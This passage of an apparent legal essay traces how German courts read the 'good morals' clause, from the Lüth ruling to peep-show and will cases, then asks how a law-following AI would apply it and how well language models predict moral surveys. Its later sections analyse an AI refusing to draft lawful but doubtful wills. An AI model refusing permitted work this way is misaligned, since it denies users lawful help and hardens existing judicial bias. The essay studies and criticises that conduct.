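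Neither court asked the people what they felt. According to Anstötz, "popular feeling" in practice meant Hitler's will, since Hitler claimed the authority to say what the people felt. Many Germans shared the regime's hatreds, so a survey might not have helped the regime's victims. But the rulings show how easily a government can pass off its own views as the people's when a clause refers to a feeling that nobody has to prove. German courts now give weight to constitutional values, which Anstötz attributes partly to the lessons of those years.

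The Basic Law makes the basic rights binding on judges as well as on parliament and officials, and it forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. A written list of rights would not have been enough by itself, because the Weimar constitution had one and the government still suspended its main freedoms in February 1933.

### Lüth's boycott call

In September 1950 Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's state press office, spoke to film distributors and directors at the opening of a German film week. He objected to the return of Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi-era antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß*. A court had acquitted Harlan, but Lüth said the judgment was in substance a condemnation. When the producers of Harlan's new film challenged Lüth to justify himself, he published an open letter saying that all decent Germans had both a right and a duty to protest against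 Harlan and even to boycott him.

The film's producer and distributor sued under § 826, which courts use both to award damages and to order people to stop what they are doing. The regional court in Hamburg ordered Lüth, on pain of a fine or imprisonment, to stop urging cinemas not to show the film and the public not to see it. The judges thought that decency ruled out the boycott Lüth believed it demanded.

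Lüth complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958), usually called the Lüth ruling, reasons as follows:

1. Basic rights are mainly a defence against the state, and the film companies were not the state.
2. The basic rights also form an objective order of values, centred on the freedom of human beings to develop within society. These values apply throughout the legal system, so judges must interpret private law in their spirit.
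3. General clauses such as § 826 are the "points of entry" for basic rights into private law, because judges who apply them must start from the values in the constitution.
4. A judge exercises public power. If she ignores the influence of basic rights on private law, her judgment violates the constitution, and the losing party can bring a constitutional complaint.
5. The constitution allows "general laws" to restrict free speech, and § 826 can be one of them. But judges must read such a law in the light of how much a democracy depends on free speech, so the right also limits the law that restricts it.
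6. The judge then weighs the speaker's freedom against the interests he harms, considering all the circumstances.

On this basis the Constitutional Court set the injunction aside. It gave weight to the fact that Lüth had spoken on a matter of public importance and not for his own profit.

Lawyers call the doctrine the indirect effect of constitutional rights. If a landlord rejects a tenant for his politics and the tenant sues under a general clause, the judge has to take into account both the tenant's freedom of opinion and the landlord's freedom to choose his contracts. The rejection does not by itself violate the constitution, as it would if the rights had direct effect and bound private people as they bind public authorities. The dispute remains one of private law, and the Federal Constitutional Court does not correct a civil judge's ordinary mistakes.

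The legal-order reading of the decency formula has no ranking of its own. The doctrine supplies one, because constitutional values prevail over ordinary statutes and custom. But it does not rank basic rights against each other, and in many private disputes both sides can invoke a basic right.

### The daughter's guarantee

In 1982 an estate agent wanted to raise his credit limit from 50,000 to 100,000 marks, and his savings bank asked for a guarantee from his daughter. She was 21, had no assets and took home about 1,150 marks a month as an unskilled worker. She signed a guarantee for up to 100,000 marks plus interest and costs. The 100,000 marks alone equalled more than seven years of her take-home pay. A bank employee had told her that it was no big obligation and that he needed the signature for his records. Nobody mentioned that the form also covered her father's other debts to the bank,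 including a building loan of about 2.5 million marks.

Some years later the father's business failed and the bank demanded the money from her. In 1989 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the bank, but in October 1993 the Constitutional Court overturned that judgment. It held that civil courts must use the general clauses to correct a contract that burdens one side unusually heavily and results from that side's much weaker bargaining position. The Federal Court of Justice then had to decide the case again.

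In its new ruling, *BGH NJW 1994, 1341* (1994), the court still held that a guarantee is not immoral merely because it is one-sided or because the guarantor cannot pay. Freedom of contract includes the freedom to take foolish risks. But this freedom justifies holding someone to a ruinous promise only if she could decide freely and understand the consequences. A young adult whose father asks her to sign is likely to think of him rather than how the guarantee could affect her over the next thirty years.

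The court then had to explain why pressure within the family should count against the bank. It found that the father had breached § 1618a BGB, under which parents and children owe each other assistance and consideration. The bank had asked for the guarantee, and it either must have realised that the daughter could never pay or had deliberately ignored this. The judges therefore attributed the father's conduct to the bank. They added that the employee had played down the risk, and held the guarantee void under § 138.

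The constitution alone did not supply this answer. A bank can also appeal to freedom of contract, and a rule that lets guarantors escape may make it harder for families without other security to borrow. The Constitutional Court required judges to examine whether the guarantor had been in a position to refuse, not just whether she had signed as an adult. To decide that, the Bundesgerichtshof used a family-law statute, its experience of how banks and families behave, and "generally recognised views" about what parents owe their grown-up children.

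Conventional morality therefore still played a part, but the ruling would stand even if that morality changed. If most Germans came to believe that a good daughter always signs for her father, the guarantee would look more respectable under the majority reading of the decency formula. But the daughter's position would be worse under the court's main argument, because the stronger expectation would make it harder for her to refuse.

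### Conditions on marriage

The Basic Law protects both the right to leave property by will and marriage, including the freedom to choose a spouse. These basic rights regularly conflict in inheritance cases, so the Basic Law could have supported either the strict or the lenient rulings on wills benefiting a mistress.

The Hohenzollern case concerned the family of the last German emperor. Under an inheritance contract of 1938, a descendant could inherit the family fortune only if he married a woman of equal birth under the house rules. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the clause in 1998. In 2004 the Constitutional Court objected that the civil courts had not properly examined whether such a clause could put indirect pressure on an heir's freedom to marry. The clause ruled out nearly all women, and the property at stake was large. The court did not say when other conditions would go too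 far.

Munich's appeal court, the OLG München, dealt with a narrower condition in *Frage der Sittenwidrigkeit einer Enterbung für den Fall der Heirat einer bestimmten* (2024). The owner of a hotel and gourmet restaurant left his estate equally to two sons from different marriages, but added that the elder would be disinherited if he married his girlfriend, whom the will named. The son married her in 2018, and the father died in 2022. The lower court considered the condition immoral, but the appeal court upheld it and ordered a certificate naming the younger son as sole heir.

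The appeal judges weighed the pressure on the elder son against the father's freedom and found the pressure slight. The son would receive his compulsory share in any case, and he had completed his training and had a permanent job. The father had objected to only one woman, rather than to almost all women, and his aim was to keep her from influencing the business he had built up. He could also have waited for the wedding and then disinherited his son, giving the marriage as his reason, and no court would have intervened. The judges called his conduct questionable in human terms but legally acceptable. They noted that the freedom to make a will includes the freedom to ignore the convictions of the majority, a principle that also protects a man who leaves his money to his lover.

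They were also right to distinguish between conditions settled before the testator dies and those still open afterwards. While the father lived, the son could not secure the inheritance by obeying, since his father could change the will at any time. If the son had still been unmarried when his father died, he would have had to choose between inheriting a known fortune and marrying a particular woman.

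The judges also said that the threat was not suited to influencing the son, because he knew of it and married anyway. But if defiance shows that there was no serious pressure, hardly any condition on marriage can be immoral, because the heirs who come to court are mostly those who defied the condition. Heirs who give in usually receive their inheritance and have no reason to sue.

The older rulings that the OLG München lists also cast doubt on how much the constitution changed. A court in Rostock in 1890 and the Reichsgericht in 1913 already refused to let testators buy decisions that should be a person's free moral choice. In 1956, seven years after the Basic Law took effect, the Federal Court of Justice upheld a condition that a son could inherit the family farm only if he divorced his wife. More recently, an appeal court in Frankfurt rejected a will that made grandchildren's inheritance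 depend on regular visits to their grandfather. Judges had thus reached the principle of free choice before the Basic Law, and still sometimes overlooked it afterwards. The Lüth doctrine's contribution is that a disappointed heir can also complain to the Federal Constitutional Court.

### Masks from Nigeria

Besides constitutional values, judges have drawn on other values from outside German public opinion. In June 1972 the Federal Court of Justice heard a dispute over insurance for a shipment of African masks and figures from Nigeria to Hamburg (BGHZ 59, 83). Nigeria had forbidden the export of such works to protect its cultural heritage. The ban did not bind anyone in Germany and served no German interest.

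The court nevertheless held that the contract offended good morals. It relied on a convention against the illicit trade in cultural property, which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, had adopted in 1970. West Germany was not yet bound by the convention either, but the judges took it as proof of a fundamental conviction among nations that every state may protect its heritage and that practices that damage it are reprehensible. To preserve decency in the international art trade, they refused to protect the export under private law.

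Bleckmann (1974) explains in *Sittenwidrigkeit wegen Verstoßes gegen den ordre public international* how far this went beyond earlier rulings. Courts applying the decency formula had looked to the German people's sense of decency, not the community of nations'. In two cases about breaches of American export embargoes, the Federal Court of Justice had voided contracts only because the embargoes also served West Germany's defence. The Reichsgericht had been willing to respect a foreign ban if it reflected moral views common to all civilised states, but it established those views by comparing national laws. Bleckmann points out that UNESCO had not expressly called illegal exports morally reprehensible, so the court made that judgement itself.

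He finds a closer parallel in Ontario. In *Re Drummond Wren* (1945), a judge struck down a private agreement that prevented the sale of land to Jews. The judge's evidence of public policy included the United Nations Charter, which was not part of Canadian law, and speeches by Churchill and de Gaulle. Three years later, another Canadian court disagreed with the judge's approach.

An agreement among governments is a kind of convention, but it is not the morality of any people. Diplomats may sign a text that their voters have never heard of, and governments may praise a text without wanting it to bind them. Germany, for example, did not ratify the UNESCO convention until 2007, so a West German court had treated as a basic moral conviction something that the legislature did not make law for another 35 years. The result is still easy to defend without the convention, because a country that has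 lost much of its art to foreign buyers has a strong claim to keep the rest, and a dealer who smuggles it out knows that he is breaking that country's law.

### Critical morality or a more durable convention?

The Lüth ruling gives some reason to doubt that a court moves from conventional to critical morality when it prefers the constitution to public opinion. The ruling required judges to start from the values that society had adopted in its constitution at that stage of its cultural and spiritual development. On this account, the Basic Law records what a society believed, or was willing to commit itself to, at a certain time, and like a convention, it has authority because society adopted it.

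A constitution can also lead judges back to current opinion. Article 2 of the Basic Law guarantees the free development of one's personality only within the limits of the "moral law". In May 1957, eight months before Lüth, the Constitutional Court relied on that limit when it upheld the criminal ban on sex between men. As evidence of what the moral law required, the court cited, among other things, the teaching of the two large Christian churches, from which much of the population took its moral standards. The order of values did not help gay men as long as the judges who interpreted it shared the majority's view of them.

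But the Basic Law was meant to do more than record opinion in 1949. Its first article describes inviolable human rights as the basis of every human community, which is a claim about all societies, not only the one that adopted the text. Words such as "dignity" are also too abstract to settle on their own a case about a bank guarantee, which nobody had in mind when the text was written. A judge who applies them has to argue from principle, as she would in critical morality.

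The values in the constitution are therefore conventional in origin, but judges have to apply them largely by critical reasoning. The losing party can at least cite the constitution's text against the judges, whereas the moral law in the 1954 decision was unwritten. But a judge can also present her own disputed moral opinion as a requirement of the constitution. Parliament cannot then correct her by an ordinary vote, and if she relies on human dignity, it cannot do so even by amending the constitution.

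### Dignity in the peep show

The Federal Administrative Court's peep-show ruling of 1981 (BVerwGE 64, 274) tests this concern, because the court defended the dignity of women who had agreed to perform. In a peep show, customers sit in separate booths and pay to look through a window at a naked woman, who cannot see them. German trade law requires a licence to put people on show, and the authorities must refuse it if the show would offend good morals. Grupp, Stelkens and Hellmich (2026) set out the court's argument in *Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)*, a model answer for law students.

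The court took good morals to include the values of the constitution, above all human dignity. Degrading someone to an object violates that dignity, and the court held that a peep show does this to the performer. The operator offers her like an object for the sexual stimulation of customers she cannot see, and they buy the sight of her much as they would buy goods from a vending machine. The women's consent made no difference, the court held, because nobody can waive their own dignity.

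Critics object that dignity includes the freedom to decide how to live, and that the state should not practise the old paternalism of telling a woman how to respect her own dignity. The Berlin court later made the same objection in the Café Pssst case.

Defenders of the ruling reply that dignity is also an objective value, which matters beyond the individual, so the state may defend it at public commercial events even against the wishes of those taking part. On this view, the ban does not protect the performers from themselves. A Bavarian court added that such shows encourage people to see all women as objects for sale. Grupp and colleagues find this reply good enough to justify a ban, but they stress that the rulings are highly controversial and that the opposite view is also defensible.

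The reply avoids the charge of paternalism, since a person's consent cannot waive other people's interests. But the court's argument now depends on a question of fact, whether peep shows make men treat other women worse, and anyone who bans a trade on that ground should have evidence. It is also odd to close a woman's workplace to improve how the public sees women in general. The state then uses her as a means to an end she may not share, even though it objected to the operator treating her as a means.

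The distinctions between peep shows and other parts of the sex trade are no more convincing. In the model answer, striptease is acceptable because it is a form of dance and lacks the vending-machine effect. Prostitution is acceptable because the woman can choose her clients and so remains an acting person. A pornographic film is acceptable because the film stands between the woman and the viewer. A peep-show performer might reply that the glass also stands between her and the customer, and that she prefers it to being touched. Whether she counts as an object seems to depend on which details the judge finds degrading.

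The Federal Administrative Court did not rely on dignity consistently either. It relied on the feelings of most of the population when it considered sexual intercourse on stage, and on prevailing opinion in a later ruling on good morals. A court that can choose between dignity and public feeling still depends on opinion, because it can use whichever supports its conclusion.

### Makwanyane and public opinion

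In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), South Africa's new Constitutional Court rejected public opinion as a measure more firmly than any of these German rulings. It had to decide whether the death penalty violated the interim constitution, which prohibited cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment but did not mention executions. The state argued that most South Africans wanted to keep the death penalty.

Arthur Chaskalson, president of South Africa's Constitutional Court, was prepared to assume that most South Africans supported the death penalty for extreme cases of murder. He held that public opinion might have some relevance but could not replace the court's duty to interpret the constitution. If public opinion were decisive, he reasoned, there would be no need for constitutional courts, because parliament could represent the public. He wrote that rights exist for people who cannot protect themselves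 through the democratic process, including social outcasts. All eleven judges agreed that the death penalty for murder was unconstitutional.

Several of them nevertheless appealed to *ubuntu*, an African idea of shared humanity that South Africans had in common, and argued that executions contradicted it. They were holding the majority to a value that it professed and that the interim constitution had referred to less than two years earlier.

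Chaskalson's reasoning applies less easily to private law. In *Makwanyane*, two men sentenced to death faced the state, and the court only had to decide whether the constitution protected them. When two brothers dispute a will, both have a basic right, so setting public opinion aside does not settle who inherits. The wording of the law also differs. The South African constitution did not require judges to consult public opinion, so they needed no special reason to ignore it. § 138 refers to good morals, and a German judge who wants to apply the constitution instead needs the argument from *Lüth* to explain why "good morals" now means constitutional values.

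## How a law-following AI would apply a good-morals clause

A judge who prefers constitutional values to public opinion has to defend that choice in a judgment, which a higher court can reverse. People now ask AI systems to draft wills and contracts, and some legal scholars want developers to build these systems to obey the law. Such an AI would have to deal with § 138 BGB, which relies on good morals without defining them.

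### Law as a target for AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, especially when the agents work for a government. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. A law-following agent would be loyal to its user but refuse to break the law for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, relates this to the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person must still obey the law.

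A developer could instead make an AI do whatever its user intends, but the AI would then also serve criminals. Or the developer could give the AI ethical limits, but the developer would usually choose those limits. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this problem with an incident from early 2024. Google had tuned its Gemini image generator to produce more diverse pictures, and the generator portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products.

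O'Keefe and colleagues see law as more legitimate than ethics because elected bodies make it and independent courts check it. They also think that people largely agree on where to find the law, that legal rules are usually clearer than ethical maxims, and that courts can authoritatively settle disputes about legal rules, whereas ethics has no such procedure. They do not claim that obeying the law is enough, or that an AI should never reason about morality.

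Since 2025 the idea has become part of a wider field called legal alignment. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They want developers to use the content of legal rules, lawyers' methods of interpretation, and legal structures such as the duty of loyalty. They describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other approaches to safe and ethical AI should supplement. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

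Earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few fixed rules into code, which would hardly work for "good morals". O'Keefe and colleagues answer that AI systems can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. *Learning Societal Values from Law*, an earlier online essay, even treats open-ended standards as an advantage, because at "run-time" they fill gaps that nobody could have foreseen when drafting the rule.

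*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) examines one such standard, reasonableness. This standard brings social and commercial customs into the law, but only those the law approves of. In 1932, for example, an American court found it unreasonable to run a tugboat without a radio, although few tugboat owners had installed one. An AI that relied only on what most owners did would have got the case wrong. It would also misapply § 138 if it copied abuses that had become common among merchants.

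### The inheritance argument

These scholars turn to law partly to avoid imposing some group's morality on everyone else. A good-morals clause seems to defeat that purpose:

1. A law-following AI does what the law requires.
2. A good-morals clause is part of the law.
3. The clause takes its content from prevailing moral opinion.
4. Where the clause applies, the AI therefore does what prevailing moral opinion requires.

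On this inheritance argument, the AI takes over a morality that its designers never chose and may not even have examined.

The argument assumes more obedience than the proposal demands. O'Keefe first presented the idea in a series of online posts in 2022, and in the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1* he explained that he meant "some defined set of human-originating rules", not all laws. The 2025 article leaves the list open, mentions core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and warns that obeying every law may be too burdensome. Designers could therefore leave § 138 off the list. But an assistant that drafts wills is of little use if it ignores the rules on their validity. Kolt and colleagues include private law among the options. They also insist that a robustly aligned AI would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, which would presumably exclude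 § 138 as National Socialist courts applied it.

Even if the clause is on the list, it may not require the AI to do anything, because good-morals clauses mostly void transactions and seldom forbid acts. A man breaks no law by writing a will that the clause makes void, and neither does the lawyer who drafts it. An AI that refuses only illegal actions would have no reason to refuse to help him. Section 826, the clause on damages, comes closer to a prohibition. An AI that ran a campaign to ruin a shopkeeper could be doing something for which a human would owe damages.

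Designers could still turn § 138 into a prohibition by accident. Boeglin discusses an old distinction between conduct rules, which guide the public, and decision rules, which tell officials how to handle a case. § 138 is mainly a decision rule, because it tells judges which transactions not to enforce. Boeglin considers, as one option among several, an AI that looks for the moral message behind the law when the law gives no express answer. Such an AI might infer from a series of voided wills that leaving money to a lover is wrong, and then discourage a client from making a will that a court would uphold.

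The third premise is the most doubtful. German courts also draw on statutes, on their own earlier decisions and on the constitution, which can override majority opinion. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a law-following AI will at least need "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand what the law requires. It would have to find out what a society's morality is, as an anthropologist does, but it would not need to share it. That would be enough if good morals meant majority opinion. But if Haberstumpf is right that judges select the standard by their own sense of justice, a description of public morality will often not be enough to determine what the clause requires.

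A narrower conclusion holds despite these objections. An AI that learns the clause from court rulings inherits whatever mixture of public opinion, legal principle and personal conviction the judges relied on. It does not have to approve of the result, just as a lawyer can tell a client that his will is probably void without thinking any worse of him.

That distance could shrink if developers adopted another idea Kolt and colleagues discuss. They worry that an AI may obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, and suggest that it might take what Hart called the "internal point of view", accepting the law as a standard for its own conduct. Hart thought people could accept a legal system this way without thinking it morally right. But an AI that tried to follow the spirit of the mistress-will rulings of the 1950s would have to discourage gifts to lovers, because the judges thought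 such gifts offended against marriage.

### One will under four policies

Suppose a childless man who is still married, but has long lived apart from his wife, asks an AI to draft a will leaving everything to the woman he lives with. To see the effect of the changes in German law, imagine him making the same request in 1956, 1975 and 2026.

The AI could predict what a court would decide, estimate what the public thinks, judge for itself whether the will is fair, or explain the legal risk and leave the choice to him.

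| Policy | 1956 | 1975 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the court | Probably void, unless the partner can prove a respectable motive | Probably valid at least in part; the wife's share is uncertain | Almost certainly valid; the wife can claim her compulsory share |
| Estimate public opinion | Probably hostile to the affair; opinion of the will unknown | Less certain on both points | A majority condemns affairs; opinion of the will unknown |
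| Reason about fairness | Fair, if the wife is provided for | The same | The same |
| Explain the risk | High risk; the AI drafts the will if he still wants it | Moderate risk; the same | Low risk; the same |

**Predicting the court.** O'Keefe and colleagues find it intuitively appealing for an AI to interpret the law as it predicts a court would, because courts have the authority to settle what the law means. This policy would have helped the client in 1956. The AI could have told him that after his death his partner would have to prove a respectable motive, and advised him to write down truthfully what she had done for him. But if the AI had treated its prediction as a reason to refuse, he would have left without a will.

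An AI predicting how a court would rule must ignore some things that might affect the judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want it to assume that it could bribe a judge or hide evidence. They compare its task to that of American federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule and should not base the prediction on a judge being corrupt.

A good-morals clause makes it harder to decide whether a judge's own morality should count. Güde attributed the 1954 ruling on engaged couples largely to Weinkauff's personality. If he was right, someone who knew Weinkauff could have predicted the ruling better than someone who knew only the law. A client who wants to know whether a court would uphold his will needs the more accurate prediction. But an AI that used that prediction to decide what the law required would be treating Weinkauff's convictions as law.

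A man who was 40 in 1956 might live until 1990, and no court would consider his will before he died. The AI would also have to predict how judges would think a generation later, or advise him to make the will again if the courts became more lenient.

**Estimating public opinion.** In 1956 the AI could only have guessed what the public thought of such a will, and it could do little better today, because Pew's surveys cover affairs but not wills. If it took the majority's disapproval of affairs as the test, it might warn the client that his will offends good morals, although the courts would almost certainly uphold it. Boeglin also suggests using polling data, but to work out what users ordinarily want when their instructions leave a gap. Polls can be useful for that without being used to determine whether the client may have what he wants.

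**Reasoning about fairness.** An AI could argue that the wife has her compulsory share, that the partner has shared the man's life for years, and that the property is his to give. These reasons don't depend on the year, so the answer stays the same as long as the wife's needs do. This is the only one of the four policies under which the AI would have told the client in 1956 that the courts were wrong.

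It would not have helped his partner, because the court, not the AI, would have decided whether she inherited. O'Keefe and colleagues also fear that an AI relying on its own judgement of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the legal order's stability. An AI in 1956 might also not have reasoned as liberally as the one in the table. If its developers had trained it on the writing of the time, it might have agreed with the Grand Senate. Researchers have begun to measure whose moral views today's systems reproduce.

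**Explaining the risk.** Boeglin suggests that an AI might largely leave ethical questions that the law does not settle to its user, as agents often do with the people they work for. For the will, this is the best of the four policies. The AI still has to predict what a court would do, but it tells the client what may happen to his property and lets him decide whether the risk is worth taking. If his partner later loses in court, she will at least have had the chance to argue her case.

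The policy works much less well when the user is the person the clause is meant to protect others from. Suppose a bank asks an AI to draft a guarantee of a man's loan for his daughter to sign, though she has no assets and earns little. The AI explains that a court may void the guarantee. The bank accepts that risk because it loses little if the guarantee is void, and many guarantors will pay without consulting a lawyer. The daughter bears the harm but has no say in the bank's decision. The AI therefore has a good reason to refuse to draft the ruinous terms, or at least to insist that the bank inform her properly and give her time to take advice. It can rely on the courts' rulings about guarantees, without asking what the public thinks of her father.

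### Forty old rulings and six new ones

An AI's prediction of how a court will rule depends on which past rulings it counts. Suppose it has 46 decisions on wills like the client's, and the courts voided the will in the 40 older cases and upheld it in the 6 recent ones. A simple count gives a probability of 40/46, or 87 per cent, that the next court will void the will. But if the highest court changed the law before the six recent cases, the 40 older ones are almost no help in predicting the next ruling, and all six rulings under the new law upheld the will.

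Giving old rulings less weight does not solve the problem. If each counts for a quarter of a recent one, they still outweigh the recent rulings by ten to six, and the estimate only falls to 62.5 per cent. If the courts decide two more such cases a year and uphold every will, the simple count will take another 17 years to reach 50 per cent. It may take longer, because fewer relatives will sue once they expect to lose. A law student who read only the decision that changed the law would predict better than an AI that counts all 46.

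A language model could give old judgments too much weight if they and the commentaries on them outnumber the new ones in its training data. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to look up current statutes and cases. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in legislatures and courts updating the law "automatically", but add that developers must also keep their legal databases and tests up to date.

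Better databases can give an AI new rulings without delay, but the rulings themselves will still lag behind society's moral views. In 1969, an AI with perfect knowledge of German law would have expected the Federal Court of Justice to void at least part of a will in which a married man favoured his lover, even though newspapers and lawyers had already attacked the strict approach to such wills.

### From a few judgments to every draft

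Courts see only the wills that somebody contests, whereas an AI could apply the courts' view to every will it is asked to draft. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to make a will like the client's, relatives contest 30 of them, and the courts void 26. If people relied on AI systems that refused to draft any will a court would probably void, none of the 1,000 wills would be drafted, including the 970 that nobody would have contested. This is one way AI systems could magnify existing legal biases as well as mirror them, as Kolt and colleagues warn they might.

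Most of these refusals would affect people whose private lives the majority condemns. Constitutional rights may protect them, but only once judges recognise that the rights apply. In 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court still upheld the ban on sex between men, so an AI that followed its rulings exactly would have given gay men no more protection than the court did.

The AI would also adopt the judges' social outlook, including the class prejudices that Haberstumpf warned of. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a related danger, that a single American district judge could change the law for all law-following AI systems and so spread a personal legal philosophy across the country. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country should hear such disputes first. This would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge but do little about a prejudice that most judges share.

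Which place's law the AI follows also matters. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the country where the AI operates, the location of its servers, and the homes of its developer, its user and the people its actions affect. The choice could have decided the client's case in 2000, because a wish to continue the affair no longer made a gift void in France, but a purely sexual motive could still do so in Germany. Some of these options make little sense for a clause about a community's morals. If the client and his whole family live in Cologne, a server in Virginia is no reason to judge his will by Virginia's morals.

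An AI that refuses to draft doubtful wills could also keep the law from changing. If an AI had talked the testator in the 1970 case out of his will, the Federal Court of Justice would have missed that chance to drop its presumption about motive. If the Berlin judges who referred the case had only followed a prediction of that court's decision, they would have applied the presumption again.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems which never resisted the law or contested settled interpretations of it would cause problems of their own. Reform under § 138 does not require disobedience, because the client may lawfully write a will that a court is likely to void, and his partner may lawfully ask the court to change its mind. An AI that refuses to draft the will therefore hinders reform without preventing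 any breach of the law.

The AI's advice could seem to confirm the old rule. If assistants advise people against leaving property to their lovers, fewer people will do so, and a judge might take the rarity of such wills as evidence that decent people disapprove of them. Kolt and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in lawmaking, where AI systems could help write the laws that govern them.

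### The reply from accountability

Defenders of law-following AI can answer that an AI with its own morality would be worse. If it turned the client away because it considered his relationship wrong, he could not appeal. He might never learn which principle it had applied or who had chosen it, and the same principle could affect millions of other users. By contrast, critics could read and attack the court's reasons in the 1968 mistress-will ruling, and the court changed its position two years later. Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law.

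This is a strong argument against letting an AI's private morality decide whether people can make a will. But O'Keefe and colleagues' reasons for trusting law apply only partly to a good-morals clause. The legislature enacted § 138, but not the presumption that a married man leaves money to his lover in return for sex. "Good morals" is also no clearer than an ethical maxim. The remaining safeguards are public hearings, written reasons and appeals, which all depend on somebody bringing a case. The client's partner can bring one only if the client has made a will. Accountability is therefore a reason for an AI to tell the client what the courts have decided and then draft the will he asks for.

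## Whose moral opinions language models reproduce

A judge could ask a language model what fair and just thinkers feel about a contract and have an answer in a minute, whereas a survey takes months. Before relying on the answer, she would need to know whether the model predicts people's views accurately, whether it gives the same view when someone asks for its own, and whether its predictions stay accurate when opinion changes.

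A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. According to Pew, 55 per cent of Germans considered affairs unacceptable in 2025. A model might state that figure correctly but reply that affairs are a private matter when a user asks it the survey question. It might also still give 55 per cent in 2040, after opinion has changed.

### Predicting survey answers

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, ran an early test, now mainly of historical interest. They compared GPT-2, GPT-3 and another early model with Pew's 2013 survey and with the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries rate how justifiable they consider prostitution and other conduct. In one method, they used the probabilities a model assigned to two versions of a sentence, such as one saying that getting a divorce in a certain country is "always justifiable"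 and one saying it is "never justifiable". In the other, they gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions.

Ramezani and Xu then correlated the models' scores with the survey averages for each country and topic. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. On the World Values Survey, GPT-3 reached 0.41 with sentence endings and 0.35 with multiple-choice questions. On Pew's survey, it reached 0.50 with sentence endings and 0.66 with multiple-choice questions. The models matched the survey averages more closely for rich Western countries than for others, but even there GPT-3 rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than respondents did.

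Two years later the scores were much higher. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models on the same two surveys, the newest from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3. They told each model to recall a country's norms, reason about the practice and then rate it, and they averaged five answers. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.89. The average across all models was 0.82 for Western countries and 0.61 for the rest.

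These figures depend on the method as well as the model. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) measured only 0.50 for GPT-4o on the World Values Survey with a prompt that simply asked for a rating. If the wording of a prompt makes so much difference, a litigant could try several wordings and show the court the one that suited him.

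A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. People nearly everywhere condemn wife-beating more than divorce, so a model that gave every country identical ratings would still correlate with the survey to some extent. The correlation would also stay the same if every rating were too lenient by the same amount.

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri used a scale from −1 (unacceptable) to +1 (acceptable). Their best models were wrong by an average of 0.32 for prostitution, 0.23 for affairs and 0.20 for gambling. German opinion of gambling in Pew's 2013 survey comes to −0.06 on this scale, so an error of average size could turn a narrow balance against gambling into a clear balance in its favour. German opinion of affairs was at −0.49, so an error of average size would still leave most people who took a side condemning them.

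Models may also do well on these surveys because their training data included the results. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, although its scores differed from the published ones. They also trained GPT-2 on part of the World Values Survey and tested it on the rest. The correlation rose to 0.76 for countries missing from the training data, but only to 0.51 for topics missing from it. A court would mostly ask about missing topics, such as whether a mistress should keep her legacy. GPT-2 is an old model, and newer ones may generalise better, but nobody can check this for wills until a survey asks about them.

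### The models' own answers

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own answer differs from its prediction of how people would answer in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, first without naming a country, then telling the models to answer as if they came from a particular country, and finally asking them to predict how someone from that country would answer. The table shows the average gap between the model's answer and the answers people gave, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible distance.

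| Model | No country named | As if from the country | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

For three of the four models, predictions came closest to public opinion. A judge who wants to know what Germans think should therefore ask the model to predict their opinion, because the question "Is this contract indecent?" invites the model's own answer. But even GPT-5.4's predictions closed only about a fifth of the gap with public opinion. Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable because the models had to choose a single option. If people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, the best single answer still leaves a gap of 0.4.

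The predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose values differ noticeably from the models' usual answers. For Britain, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.01, and Qwen's predictions were worse than its answers when no country was specified. The test did not include Germany, but German opinion is probably closer to British than to Jordanian, so a similarly small gain is likely. All four models did well on questions about religion but much worse on topics such as trust in institutions.

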